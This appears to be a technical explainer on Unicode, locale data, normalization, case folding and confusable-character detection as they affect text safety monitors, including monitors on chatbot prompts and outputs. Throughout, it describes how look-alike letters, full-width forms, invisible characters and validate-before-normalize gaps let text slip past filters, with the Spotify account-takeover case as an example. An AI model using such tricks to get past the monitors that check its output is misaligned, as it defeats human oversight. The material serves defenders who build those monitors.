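# Unicode, Local Writing Conventions and the Limits of Text Safety Monitors

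## Characters, locales and the monitors that read text

A text safety monitor is a program that checks text for abuse, fraud, private data or other harmful content, then flags the text, blocks it or passes it on depending on what it finds. Social networks run such monitors on users' posts, and companies that offer AI chatbots run them on both users' messages and the chatbot's answers. A monitor receives text as numbers, and the same visible word can correspond to several different series of numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses to number the characters of the world's writing systems, is designed to allow this, for reasons that predate any concern with monitoring.

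### One letter, from keyboard to token

When someone presses Shift and A on an English keyboard, the operating system looks up the key in the active keyboard layout and passes the number 65 (41 in hexadecimal, or base 16) to the program in use. This number is the code point for capital A, usually written U+0041. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and about 155,000 of them had been assigned characters as of Unicode 16.0 in 2024, according to Bray and Hoffman's *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, an internet standard on which characters data formats should accept.

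The key that types Latin A in an English layout types Greek capital alpha, U+0391, in a Greek layout. A Russian layout puts Cyrillic A, U+0410, on the key that types F in English. The three letters look identical in most fonts.

| Script | Capital | Code point | UTF-8 bytes | Small letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | A | U+0041 | 41 | a |
| Greek | Α | U+0391 | CE 91 | α |
| Cyrillic | А | U+0410 | D0 90 | а |

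*General Structure*, the chapter of the Unicode Standard that sets out its design, explains that letters of different scripts have separate code points even when they share a shape, sound and meaning. One reason is that many older encodings already kept such letters apart, and Unicode had to convert text from them accurately. Another is letter case. The small form of Latin A is a and the small form of alpha is α, so if the two shared a capital, a program couldn't determine which small letter to produce. The Unicode Consortium makes this argument about the capital D with a bar through it, which has three code points because it has three different small forms. The Consortium also guarantees that a character's code point will never change, so the three As will stay separate and a monitor has to handle them all.

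To store or send the letter, software turns the code point into bytes, usually with UTF-8. In 2025, 98.5% of websites used UTF-8, according to a figure cited in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). Code points up to U+007F are the old ASCII set, which covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation. Each takes one byte with the same value, so Latin A (U+0041) becomes the byte 41. For code points from U+0080 to U+07FF, the software writes the number as eleven binary digits and puts them into a two-byte template, 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx. Alpha, hexadecimal 391, is 01110 010001 in binary, which gives 11001110 10010001, or CE 91. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) notes that Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai and Chinese characters mostly take three bytes each. Most emoji take four.

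The font and the display software determine what the letter looks like. A font is a collection of drawn shapes, called glyphs, and the software picks a glyph for each code point or group of code points. Many fonts use the same outline for all three As. Conversely, an Arabic letter changes shape with its position in the word while its code point stays the same.

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model processes the identity numbers of those tokens rather than glyphs or code points. In the common byte-level design, the vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values. Training then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, as *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes. Latin A is a single byte, so it needs no merge. Alpha becomes one token if the byte pair CE 91 appeared often enough in the training text,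 and two tokens otherwise.

How well a tokenizer handles a language therefore depends on how much text in that language its builders used. Firestone and colleagues show the Serbian word Град ("city") as two tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with no letter split. OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary splits the first nine characters of the *Rigveda* in Devanagari into twelve tokens, several of which hold only part of a character. Cyrillic letters can be split too. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives an example in which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models breaks the Ukrainian letter ґ into two single-byte tokens in the middle of an ordinary word. Firestone and colleagues also point out that two strings that look alike but consist of different code points cannot have the same tokens in any tokenizer unless an earlier step has converted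 one into the other.

### Scripts, locales and CLDR

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2019) defines a script as a set of letters and other signs with a common style and history that people use to write one or more languages. Scripts and languages do not match one to one. Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset of Cyrillic, while Japanese combines four scripts: Chinese characters, two syllabaries and some Latin letters. Turkish switched from the Arabic script to the Latin script. The 2025 edition gives these examples and adds that a letter borrowed from another script often gets a second code point in the borrowing script. Commas and the digits 0 to 9 do not belong to any particular script.

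The comma poses the reverse of the problem with A, because it has one code point and several meanings. English uses it to separate thousands and French uses it to mark the decimal, so "1,234" can mean more than a thousand or a little over one. To interpret the number, a program needs to know the locale, which is a language and region together with their conventions for numbers, dates, sorting and letter case. Each locale has a short identifier, such as en_US for English in the United States. The identifier for Serbian in Serbia can include the script, as in sr_Cyrl_RS, because people write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium's *Default Content* specifies that identifiers for English and Korean, which have no such choice, leave the script out.

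The standard public record of these conventions is CLDR, which long stood for Common Locale Data Repository. Since release 49, of 22 October 2026, it has stood for Common Locale Data & Rules, according to the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026). CLDR records how each locale writes dates, times, numbers, currencies and units, forms plurals and alphabetises lists. Native speakers and linguists vet the entries. All modern operating systems and browsers use the data, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode CLDR Project*, usually through a software library. When a phone shows a file's date, the format therefore most likely comes from CLDR.

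CLDR's coverage of languages is uneven. Release 49 covers 100 languages well enough for a complete user interface, 12 well enough for documents such as spreadsheets, and 73 with little more than a phone needs to offer the language in a menu. Entries also change between releases, and release 49 made the 24-hour clock the preferred one for Argentina, Chile and three other countries. CLDR gives people who build monitors a good guide to what a date or a price normally looks like in a given place, but it doesn't cover writers who mix two conventions in one message.

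### Two kinds of monitor, four places to put them

A pattern-based monitor looks for listed words or for text that matches a regular expression, a compact formula for a kind of string, such as "four digits, a hyphen, four digits". These monitors are fast and cheap to run, and when one flags a message, its operator can see exactly which rule matched. They also match characters literally, so if the list contains PARIS in Latin letters, a PARIS whose second letter is Cyrillic does not match unless the operator has the text converted first.

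A learned monitor uses a model trained on examples to judge text. The model may be a small classifier that produces a score between 0 and 1, or a large language model that is given the message and a written policy. It can recognise a threat that contains no listed word. But its scores may be poor for text unlike its training examples, and no one can find these errors by reading a rule. Many operators run both kinds of monitor in sequence, starting with pattern matching, which needs less computation.

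The monitor's position determines who or what receives the text next. On a social network, it checks posts that people will read. In front of a chatbot, it checks prompts for a language model, whose input can include characters that are invisible on screen. Behind the chatbot, it checks outputs, which may go to a person or to a program that runs them as code or displays them as a web page. Organisations also monitor outgoing email and files for customer records or passwords, a practice known as data loss prevention. A colleague or a stranger may then read the text, or a spreadsheet program may open it.

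These readers differ from one another as much as they differ from the monitor. A person will not notice a Cyrillic A in an English word, but a language model receives different tokens and may not recover the word. A string that gets past the monitor can therefore be a serious problem on a forum but meaningless to a chatbot, or the reverse.

### When monitor and reader derive different content

A monitor can miss something when it and the final reader derive different content from the same input, meaning the same code points in the same order. A person reads the code points as displayed in a font, a program interprets them with its parser, and a language model interprets them through its tokenizer and training. For example, the five characters &#65; in a web page's source are an instruction to display a capital A. The visitor sees an A in the browser, but a monitor that searches the raw source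 finds only an ampersand, a hash sign, two digits and a semicolon.

The definition includes the word "possible" because a monitor that misreads one word may still flag the message based on the others. The mismatch can also cause a false alarm, when a monitor derives harmful content that no reader would find.

Corpus linguists, who study language by counting words in large collections of text, have met the same problem even without an adversary. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) asks for agreement between what the author wrote, what the reader sees, what the data contains and what the researcher expects the software to "see". He tested a short sentence containing emoji and look-alike letters. A person would count eight words in it, but one widely used corpus tool counted nine and two others counted thirteen. A monitor's operator also assumes that the software processes text as expected,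 but on a larger scale and usually without checking.

Paraphrase is a different problem. If someone replaces "free money" with "a gift of cash", the new words reach both the monitor and the reader intact, and a word list fails because the phrase is not on it. The remedy is a better list or a better model of meaning, and handling characters more carefully won't help. Encryption is different too, because neither a monitor nor a human can read the message without a key. In the cases that matter here, readers need only the ordinary literacy or software they already have. A language unfamiliar to the monitor also fits the definition, because a Swahili speaker understands a Swahili message at once, while a monitor trained almost entirely on English may extract very little from it.

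### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a learned monitor gives four harmful messages scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless ones scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags every message that scores at or above it. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four harmful messages (a 75% detection rate) and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones (a 20% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%. At 0.75, the monitor flags no harmless messages but misses half of the harmful ones.

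AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. For example, four harmful and five harmless messages make 20 pairs. If the harmful message scores higher in 17 pairs and lower in the other three, the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

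Suppose someone replaces a few letters in the message that scored 0.80 with look-alikes, and its score falls to 0.25. The detection rate at the 0.5 threshold drops to 50%, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. The false-positive rate stays at 20% because the harmless messages are unchanged, so an operator who watches only false alarms will not notice the drop in detection.

AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no operator could use, so a monitor with a good AUROC may still catch little harmful text at the strict thresholds operators choose. Thresholds have to be strict because harmful text is usually rare. If 1,000 of a million daily posts are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% means wrongly flagging 9,990 posts, about ten for every harmful one.

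### Unusual characters in ordinary text

A simple monitor that flags every character outside ASCII would have flagged, for punctuation alone, more than half of the abstracts in a sample of 4,000 English-language biomedical papers from 2024. Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, found typographic punctuation such as curly quotation marks and long dashes in 52.9% of these abstracts, special spaces in 27.2% and Greek letters in 11.2%.

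Such characters can also change when a text is copied. Czuma compared the published abstracts with copies from four bibliographic services. PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature, had replaced the typographic punctuation with plain ASCII in nearly every case, while another service, Crossref, kept it in 98% of the abstracts it returned. A monitor could therefore receive different sequences of code points for the same abstract, depending on where its operator fetched the text, even though no one had tried to hide anything.

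Software updates do the same to text that people never think of as having special characters. In October 2022, CLDR 42 replaced the ordinary space before "AM" or "PM" in English locales with a narrow no-break space (U+202F). OpenJDK's *Loose matching of space separators in the lenient date/time parsing mode* records that when Java 20 adopted the data, programs that read times began to reject input with an ordinary space, and some applications broke. One user complained in an OpenJDK bug report that people cannot type the new space on a normal keyboard or see the difference, so even an error message with a correct example would not help them. Since Java 23, the existing lenient mode for reading dates and times has accepted either space, but the strict mode still distinguishes them, according to Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2024).

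Emoji can contain invisible characters. The face with spiral eyes appears as one picture but consists of three code points in Di Cristofaro's breakdown: a face with crossed-out eyes, an invisible joiner and a dizziness symbol. Without the joiner, the reader sees two separate pictures.

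## Unicode normalization and what it leaves unchanged

Unicode normalization turns equivalent sequences of code points into one sequence, so that two encodings of the same character match when a program compares their code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Standard Annex #15, 2026) describes two kinds of equivalence and four normalized forms. The form an operator chooses determines which variants of a listed word a pattern-based monitor can match, but no form merges Latin A with Cyrillic А.

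### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same when displayed correctly. The letter é has its own code point, U+00E9, but it can also be written as e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which attaches to the character before it. In UTF-8, the single code point is encoded as C3 A9 and the pair as 65 CC 81, so a literal search for one does not find the other.

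Writers rarely choose between the single code point for é and the pair made of e and a combining accent, because their software chooses for them. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization*, the file manager in macOS still splits accented letters in file names. The word café can therefore be stored with the pair in a file's name and with the single code point in its text. A Korean syllable is also canonically equivalent to the letters that make it up, and the ohm sign (U+2126) to the Greek capital omega (U+03A9).

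Compatibility equivalence is a weaker relation that links characters that represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently, such as a plain A and the full-width Ａ that East Asian software uses to match the width of a Chinese character. It also links ³ with 3, the joined letters ﬁ with f and i, and a no-break space with an ordinary one. The difference is sometimes only stylistic, but in mathematics it can carry meaning, so the Unicode Consortium asks for more care with this kind of equivalence.

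### Decomposition, reordering and recomposition

Normalization begins by decomposing the string. The program looks up each character in Unicode's data and replaces it with its parts, then looks up those parts, until none can be split further. For example, é becomes e followed by the acute accent.

The program then puts combining marks into a fixed order. Every combining mark has a number called its combining class, and when a mark has a higher class than the mark after it, the program swaps them. For example, Yoruba, a Nigerian language, has a letter written as an e with a dot below and an acute accent above. Suppose this letter is stored as é followed by a combining dot below (U+0323). Decomposition gives e, accent, dot. The accent's class is 230 and the dot's is 220, so the program changes the order to e, dot, accent.

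Marks that sit on the same side of a letter generally share a class and keep their order, because their order can affect how they stack. *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization* (Dürst, 2014) gives the example of an s with four marks, two of which share a class. The marks have 24 possible orders, and 12 of these are equivalent to one another.

The D forms stop here, but the C forms then recompose the string, replacing a letter and a mark with a single character where Unicode allows it. In the Yoruba example, e and the dot become ẹ (U+1EB9). Unicode has no single character for ẹ with an acute accent, so the accent stays separate. The string started as é plus a dot and ends as ẹ plus an accent, although the reader sees the same letter throughout.

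The K in NFKD and NFKC stands for compatibility, because C already stood for composition. These two forms apply compatibility decompositions as well as canonical ones. Only three Unicode characters have a different result in each of the four normalization forms. One is ẛ (U+1E9B), a long s with a dot above, found in old Irish typefaces.

| Form | Procedure | Result for é | Result for ẛ |
|---|---|---|---|
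| NFD | Canonical decomposition, reordering | U+0065 U+0301 | U+017F U+0307 |
| NFC | As NFD, then recomposition | U+00E9 | U+1E9B |
| NFKD | Compatibility decomposition, reordering | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0073 U+0307 |
| NFKC | As NFKD, then recomposition | U+00E9 | U+1E61 |

Recomposition does not restore some characters. The Devanagari letter qa has its own code point, U+0958, but every normalized form replaces it with the letter ka and a combining dot. A Hindi list entry that contains U+0958 will never match a normalized message, so the operator has to normalize the list as well as the messages.

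Joining two normalized strings can also produce a string that is not normalized. If one piece ends in a and the next begins with a combining circumflex, NFC requires the single character â at the join. A monitor that reads a chatbot's answer in pieces as they arrive therefore has to normalize again around each join. This takes little computation, because plain ASCII text never changes under any normalization form and most other text is already in NFC. A program can check whether a string is in NFC much faster than it can convert the string.

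### What NFKC repairs and damages

NFC only merges different encodings of the same character, while NFKC also removes many differences of style.

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + combining acute accent | é | é |
| ＰＡＲＩＳ (full-width letters) | unchanged | PARIS |
| oﬃce (with a single character for ffi) | unchanged | office |
| 𝐏𝐚𝐫𝐢𝐬 (mathematical bold letters) | unchanged | Paris |
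| 2³ | unchanged | 23 |
| 1½ | unchanged | 11⁄2 |
| Pаris (with a Cyrillic а) | unchanged | unchanged |
| ٣ (Arabic-Indic digit three) | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC helps a pattern-based monitor because a single entry for PARIS also matches the full-width and mathematical versions. It also turns the narrow no-break space that CLDR 42 put before "AM" and "PM" into an ordinary space, so one rule for times can match either form. NFC does almost none of this. According to the security company GoSecure's *Unicode for Security Professionals*, NFC turns only three characters into a single ASCII character: the Greek question mark, a Greek accent and the kelvin sign.

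The same replacements cause the damage. As Dürst points out, 2³ equals 8, but NFKC turns it into 23. A price followed by a footnote mark, such as "45³", becomes 453. *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft on string matching from the web standards organisation W3C, gives the similar example of 8½, which becomes 81⁄2. The slash in that result is U+2044, the fraction slash, although the draft describes the result as ASCII. A rule that looks for "1/2" with the keyboard's slash therefore still fails to match, even though the amount has changed.

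Normalization can also make text much longer. The Arabic character U+FDFA stands for a religious phrase, and NFKC expands it from one code point to 18, and from 3 bytes to 33 in UTF-8. An operator who limits message length to protect the monitor needs to apply the limit both before and after normalization.

Advice on NFKC depends on the purpose. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames, especially where security is a concern. *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a rule in Carnegie Mellon University's SEI CERT secure-coding standard for Java, describes NFKC as often the most suitable form for checking input. The W3C advises against NFKC for most web formats, because their keywords need to match predictably and NFKC can change a string's meaning.

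A monitor can avoid much of this conflict by applying NFKC to a copy of the text and passing on the original. Di Cristofaro did something similar with his collection of social media posts. He used NFKC, which other specialists call destructive, but recorded the original spelling next to each changed word. He also converted emoji to their names first, because NFKC would have turned the ™ emoji into the letters TM. Checking only the copy can still cause a false alarm, because NFKC turns "45³" into "453", which may set off a rule that the original would not, so the original is worth checking too. Experiments are needed to measure how many misses this cleaning prevents.

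### What all four forms leave alone

Normalization follows a table of equivalences and does not compare the shapes of characters. The Cyrillic а in "Pаris" has no decomposition that leads to the Latin letter, so every normalization form keeps it. Unicode publishes a separate table of look-alikes, which conflicts with NFKC for some characters. The Arabic-Indic digit ٣ has the value three, but normalization does not turn it into the ASCII digit 3, so rules that check numbers need a separate conversion. Another example, from the W3C, is the Chinese and Japanese full stop 。, which does the same job as the English full stop but remains distinct from it. Normalization also does not add or remove the invisible joiners in emoji.

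NFKC handles even obvious-looking variants inconsistently. It turns ④ into 4 but leaves ➃ unchanged, because ➃ comes from a set of ornamental symbols without a decomposition.

Coverage also depends on the age of the software. Since Unicode 4.1, the Consortium has guaranteed that a string's normalized form will be the same in every version that includes all its characters. But a program with older Unicode data cannot decompose characters added later. Java 6 used Unicode 4.0 and Java 8 used Unicode 6.2, according to SEI CERT, so two services in the same company could normalize a newer character differently.

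Di Cristofaro may have found a case of this in Sketch Engine, one of the corpus tools he tested. It applies NFKC, yet it counted 44 variants of the letter c where he expected 45, and 35 of q where he expected 37. He took the omission to be deliberate, but outdated tables would explain both the three missing characters, which all entered Unicode in version 14 in 2021, and the tool's failure to recognise any emoji from that version or later.

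### Letter case and locale

Normalization does not affect letter case, so PARIS and paris remain different in all four forms. Programs handle case with two separate operations. Case mapping changes text to capitals or small letters, mainly for display. Case folding removes case differences, usually by replacing capitals with small letters, so that a program can compare two strings.

The German letter ß shows why the distinction between case folding and lowercasing matters. Its usual capital form is SS, and it folds to ss, so Straße ("street") and STRASSE both fold to strasse. A monitor that lowercases them instead gets straße and strasse, and a list entry for one misses the other. Bennett's *Let's talk about usernames* (2018) notes that whether StraßburgJoe and StrassburgJoe are the same user often depends on whether the program compares them in lowercase or uppercase.

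The result can also depend on the programming language. When GoSecure compared six languages, all normalized text identically but differed in case mapping. Python, Ruby and Java turned ß into SS, while Go did not. Case folding also loses a distinction that German readers need, because Maße ("dimensions") and Masse ("mass") become the same string.

Turkish is harder to handle because the correct lowercase form depends on the language of the text. Turkish has a dotted i, whose capital is İ, and a dotless ı, whose capital is I. The Unicode Consortium's *tr_Lower.txt*, a file of lowercasing rules generated from CLDR, therefore turns İ into i and I into ı. Unicode's default case folding instead turns I into i, as English requires, and İ into i followed by a combining dot.

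The name of the Turkish city Diyarbakır contains both i and ı, and is written DİYARBAKIR in capitals. Turkish rules convert the capitals to diyarbakır. The default rules produce an i with an extra dot near the beginning and an ordinary i near the end, so the result differs from the list entry diyarbakır in two places. Conversely, if a server applies Turkish rules to an English message, PARIS becomes parıs and no longer matches paris.

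ICU, a widely used Unicode library, folds case without regard to language unless the programmer selects the Turkish option, according to Microsoft's *Case mapping*. A monitor on an international platform often can't determine which option a message needs, and two or three words may not be enough to identify the language. It can check the message under both sets of rules. Treating I, ı, İ and i as one letter would be simpler, but it would make ordinary Turkish words such as ılık ("lukewarm") and ilik ("marrow") identical.

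### Checking text before a later step changes it

The order of lowercasing and NFKC normalization affects the result. Suppose a monitor lowercases a message and then applies NFKC. The message contains "ℌello", which begins with ℌ (U+210C), a mathematical capital H in black-letter style. This symbol has no lowercase mapping in Unicode, so lowercasing doesn't change it, and NFKC then turns it into an ordinary capital H. The resulting "Hello" doesn't match the monitor's list entry "hello". If the monitor applies NFKC before lowercasing, it finds the match.

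Some other characters need more than one round, because case folding can produce text that is no longer normalized. For programs that need to ignore both case and compatibility differences, the W3C gives a sequence that covers these cases: NFD, case folding, NFKD and case folding again, with NFKC at the end if anyone will see the result. The first NFD step is for 63 Greek characters whose accents could otherwise end up on the wrong letter.

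The monitor needs to expand escapes such as &#65; before it normalizes the text. The string "a&#x301;" consists entirely of ASCII characters, so no normalization form changes it, but a browser expands the escape and displays á.

More serious errors arise when one program checks the text and another transforms it. For example, a forum's monitor might search each incoming message for PARIS. A message with ＰＡＲＩＳ in full-width letters does not match, so the monitor passes it. The forum's database then applies NFKC before storing the message, so visitors see PARIS in ordinary letters, which is not the string the monitor checked.

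SEI CERT rates validating text before normalizing it as a mistake of high severity and probable likelihood, because it lets attackers bypass filters. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists the mistake as CWE-180, "Validate before canonicalize", and OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* warns Python programmers against it. Normalizing first does not make a word list complete, though, and SEI CERT describes lists of forbidden strings as useful but insufficient on their own.

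The later transformation can be hard to find because some library functions change text as a side effect. GoSecure notes that URL parsers in Python and C# lowercase the host name, and that one in Java applies NFC. An operator who searches the code only for explicit calls to a normalization function will miss these changes.

A related flaw affected Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its password-reset form ignored case when it looked up an email address, then sent the reset link to the address as the visitor had typed it. With some unusual characters, a visitor could type a different address that still matched someone else's account. Django's developers fixed the flaw by sending the link to the address stored in the account.

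### When a second pass changes the result

A function is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once (f(f(x)) = f(x)). Lowercasing is idempotent, because lowercasing "bigbird" again leaves it unchanged. All four normalization forms are idempotent too. Unicode versions 3.0 to 4.0.1 had a few exceptions, but only for sequences that do not occur in meaningful text.

Idempotence matters because several programs may clean the same message. If the monitor cleans it and the chatbot's server cleans it again, the server gets the string the monitor checked only if the second pass changes nothing. Dürst warns that a combination of two idempotent functions is not always idempotent. For example, lowercasing followed by NFKC turns ℌ into H on the first pass and H into h on the second.

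The IETF, the internet's standards body, now has rules for usernames that include an instruction to apply the rules repeatedly until the output is stable. *Applying the rules three times to get a stable output string?* (2017), an IETF mailing-list discussion, quotes this instruction and gives ℌ as one of the characters for which a second pass matters.

Spotify learned the same lesson from an attack on its users' accounts, which it described some years later in a 2013 blog post. A user wrote on its support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum's manager challenged him to take over the manager's own account, and within minutes it had a new playlist and a new password.

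Spotify kept each username as the user had typed it, along with a canonical version for comparisons. BigBird and bigbird both had the canonical version bigbird, so only one person could register the name. Spotify computed the canonical version with a function from Twisted, a Python framework. The function was supposed to be idempotent, but the first pass turned ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, written in small raised capitals, into BIGBIRD, and a second pass turned BIGBIRD into bigbird.

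The system applied the function once at registration, so it accepted BIGBIRD as a new name and created a separate account. It also applied the function once when handling a request to reset that account's password, and sent the email to the new account's owner. But when the owner followed the link, the system applied the function again to the canonical name, which produced bigbird, and changed the password of the bigbird account instead.

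The function used tables for Unicode 3.2, which did not include these raised letters. For characters in the tables, one pass gave the final result. The function's specification required the input to consist of Unicode 3.2 characters but contained no instruction to check this, and neither Twisted nor Spotify did.

Spotify first stopped all registrations, then reopened them a few hours into the incident with a temporary rule that a new name had to be identical to its canonical version. This was safe but excluded harmless names such as BigBird, which the function changes to bigbird. The permanent fix applied the function twice and rejected a name only if the second pass changed the result of the first. BigBird is accepted because both passes give bigbird, while ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ is rejected. The company could then identify the handful of hijacked accounts by looking for incorrect canonical names.

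While writing the post, Spotify's engineer found that a change in Python had introduced the flaw. Under Python 2.4, Twisted's function stopped with an error when given a character outside Unicode 3.2. A change to one of Python's standard modules in version 2.5 removed the error, and the function returned a wrong name instead.

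## Look-alike letters and mixed scripts

No normalization form changes the Cyrillic а in "Pаris", so a monitor needs another way to match that string to the Latin word. The main official guidance is Unicode Technical Standard #39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026). It contains a table of look-alike characters, a procedure for testing whether two strings look alike, and rules for detecting mixed scripts. Version 18, released on 27 August 2026, made few changes, and the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists only a clarified term and the removal of some outdated text.

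The Unicode Consortium's older *Unicode Security Considerations* (Technical Report #36) covers some of the same ground, and Hadley and Pournader still recommend reading it first. But no one has maintained it since 2014, and the Consortium plans no further updates. Newer standards, including #39, have replaced parts of it. The Consortium warns that its recommendations may conflict with the newer ones or mislead readers in other ways, so an operator who finds a conflict should follow #39.

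### Computing a skeleton

To test whether two strings look alike, a program computes an internal string called a skeleton for each. Under the standard, the strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The computation uses a file named confusables.txt, which maps characters to visual equivalents called prototypes. The file maps about 6,565 characters, according to the software developer Paul Wood in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* (2026). The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, and the prototype of œ is the two letters o and e. A character without an entry is its own prototype.

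Suppose a message contains the word "café" with a Cyrillic с at the start and an invisible joiner after it. The program computes the word's skeleton in four steps.

| Step | Characters after the step |
|---|---|
| Input | Cyrillic с (U+0441), joiner (U+200D), a, f, é (U+00E9) |
| 1. Convert to NFD | Cyrillic с, joiner, a, f, e, acute accent (U+0301) |
| 2. Remove default-ignorable characters | Cyrillic с, a, f, e, acute accent |
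| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | Latin c, a, f, e, acute accent |
| 4. Convert to NFD again | no change |

The ordinary Latin spelling of café has the same skeleton, so the two strings match. Step 2 removes the joiner because it is a default-ignorable character, one that is normally invisible. Step 4 matters when a prototype introduces a character that decomposes or a mark that is out of order. If the text contains letters from a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, the program first rearranges the characters into the order they appear on screen.

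Skeletons can look odd even when the input is plain English. The table maps capital I to small l, because they look alike in many fonts, so the skeleton of "PARIS" is "PARlS". It also maps m to rn, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, "rnodern".

Hadley and Pournader liken a skeleton to a hash code, which a program computes only to compare with other hash codes. A new Unicode version can change a character's prototype, so an operator who stores the skeletons of a word list has to recompute them after each update. Applying the computation to a skeleton returns the same skeleton, but this was not always true with versions of the table before 7.0.

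The table's data came largely from fonts. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and Mark Davis later did the same with Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed further lists, some from native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The compilers then dropped pairs that always looked different at common sizes.

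They also made the relation transitive, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, the table treats X and Z as alike. For example, a Coptic letter resembles a Greek variant of sigma, which resembles Latin c, so the Coptic letter maps to c. This keeps the test fast, since each character needs only one prototype, but it also produces matches that no reader would make. The table treats dotted i and dotless ı as equivalent because they look the same when an accent replaces the dot. The Turkish words ılık and ilik, which have different meanings, therefore share a skeleton. Measuring how similar two characters look would avoid some of these matches, but Hadley and Pournader consider that it would require too much computation and data for now.

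### Script sets and the word "Circle"

A skeleton is useful only when the program has a second string to compare it with. A script test needs only one string, which it checks for signs of mixed scripts. It first assigns each character the set of scripts that use it. A Latin letter has the set {Latin}, while digits and most punctuation belong to all scripts.

The program then adds labels for writing systems that combine several scripts. For example, a character from either of the two Japanese syllabaries also gets the label "Japanese". Latin letters and Chinese characters both get the label "Traditional Han with Latin", which is for Chinese text that includes Latin letters.

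Finally, the program intersects the characters' sets to get the resolved script set, which contains only the labels that all the characters share. If this set is empty, the string is mixed-script; otherwise it is single-script. Hadley and Pournader work through several versions of the word "Circle".

| String | Characters | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Six Latin letters | Latin, Han with Latin | Single-script |
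| СігсӀе | Six Cyrillic letters | Cyrillic | Single-script |
| Сirсlе | Cyrillic С, с, е and Latin i, r, l | Empty | Mixed-script |
| Circ1e | Five Latin letters and the digit 1 | Latin, Han with Latin | Single-script |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Six mathematical letters | All scripts | Single-script |

In the mixed version, the Latin letters have the labels {Latin, Han with Latin} and the Cyrillic letters have {Cyrillic}, so the intersection is empty.

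The all-Cyrillic version passes because the test checks only whether one script contains every character in the string. Cyrillic contains all six, and nothing in the string shows that the writer wanted an English reader to see "Circle". The digit 1 and the mathematical letters also pass, because Unicode does not assign them to any one script. NFKC turns the mathematical letters into ordinary ones, but the monitor needs the skeleton to catch the digit and the all-Cyrillic version.

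The labels for writing systems prevent some false alarms. The Chinese word for T-shirt, T恤, combines a Latin letter with a Chinese character, and both have the label "Han with Latin", so the word counts as single-script. The Japanese equivalent, Tシャツ, has no label common to all its characters, so it counts as mixed-script.

### Pairs that share a skeleton

Hadley and Pournader classify confusable pairs by their resolved script sets. Two strings are single-script confusables if they have the same skeleton and their script sets overlap. The standard's example is the Croatian word ljeto ("summer"), which a writer can encode as five code points or as four, starting with ǉ (U+01C9). Both versions are Latin. NFKC splits ǉ into l and j, so a monitor that uses NFKC matches this pair without computing a skeleton.

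If two confusable strings have no script in common, they are mixed-script confusables. An example is "paypal" in Latin letters and "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic а's. The second string mixes scripts, so its script set is empty and cannot overlap with the first. Either a script test or a skeleton comparison detects it.

The two strings in a mixed-script pair can also each use a single script, like "scope" in Latin letters and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic. Hadley and Pournader call these whole-script confusables. The term "mixed-script" can mislead because it describes the pair, not the individual words. A monitor that only tests each word for mixing will therefore pass both.

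### Six restriction levels

Some mixtures of scripts are much more common than others, so the standard also sorts strings into six restriction levels. An application chooses the loosest level it will accept. Every level includes the strings that qualify for the stricter levels above it in the table.

| Level | Strings that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | All characters are in ASCII | Circle |
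| 2. Single Script | The resolved script set is not empty | СігсӀе |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with the scripts of Japanese or Korean, or with Chinese characters and Bopomofo (Chinese phonetic letters) | Tシャツ |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other script in widespread use, but not Cyrillic or Greek | SIM-कार्ड (Hindi for "SIM card") |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Сirсlе, Toys-Я-Us |
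| 6. Unrestricted | Any string, including characters outside the identifier profile | Paris♥ |

An identifier profile is the list of characters that an application accepts in names. The standard offers a general profile that excludes obsolete letters, most symbols and default-ignorable characters, though applications can choose to allow the joiners that some languages need. Without a profile, levels 5 and 6 are the same. A separate test in the standard detects names that mix digits from different number systems.

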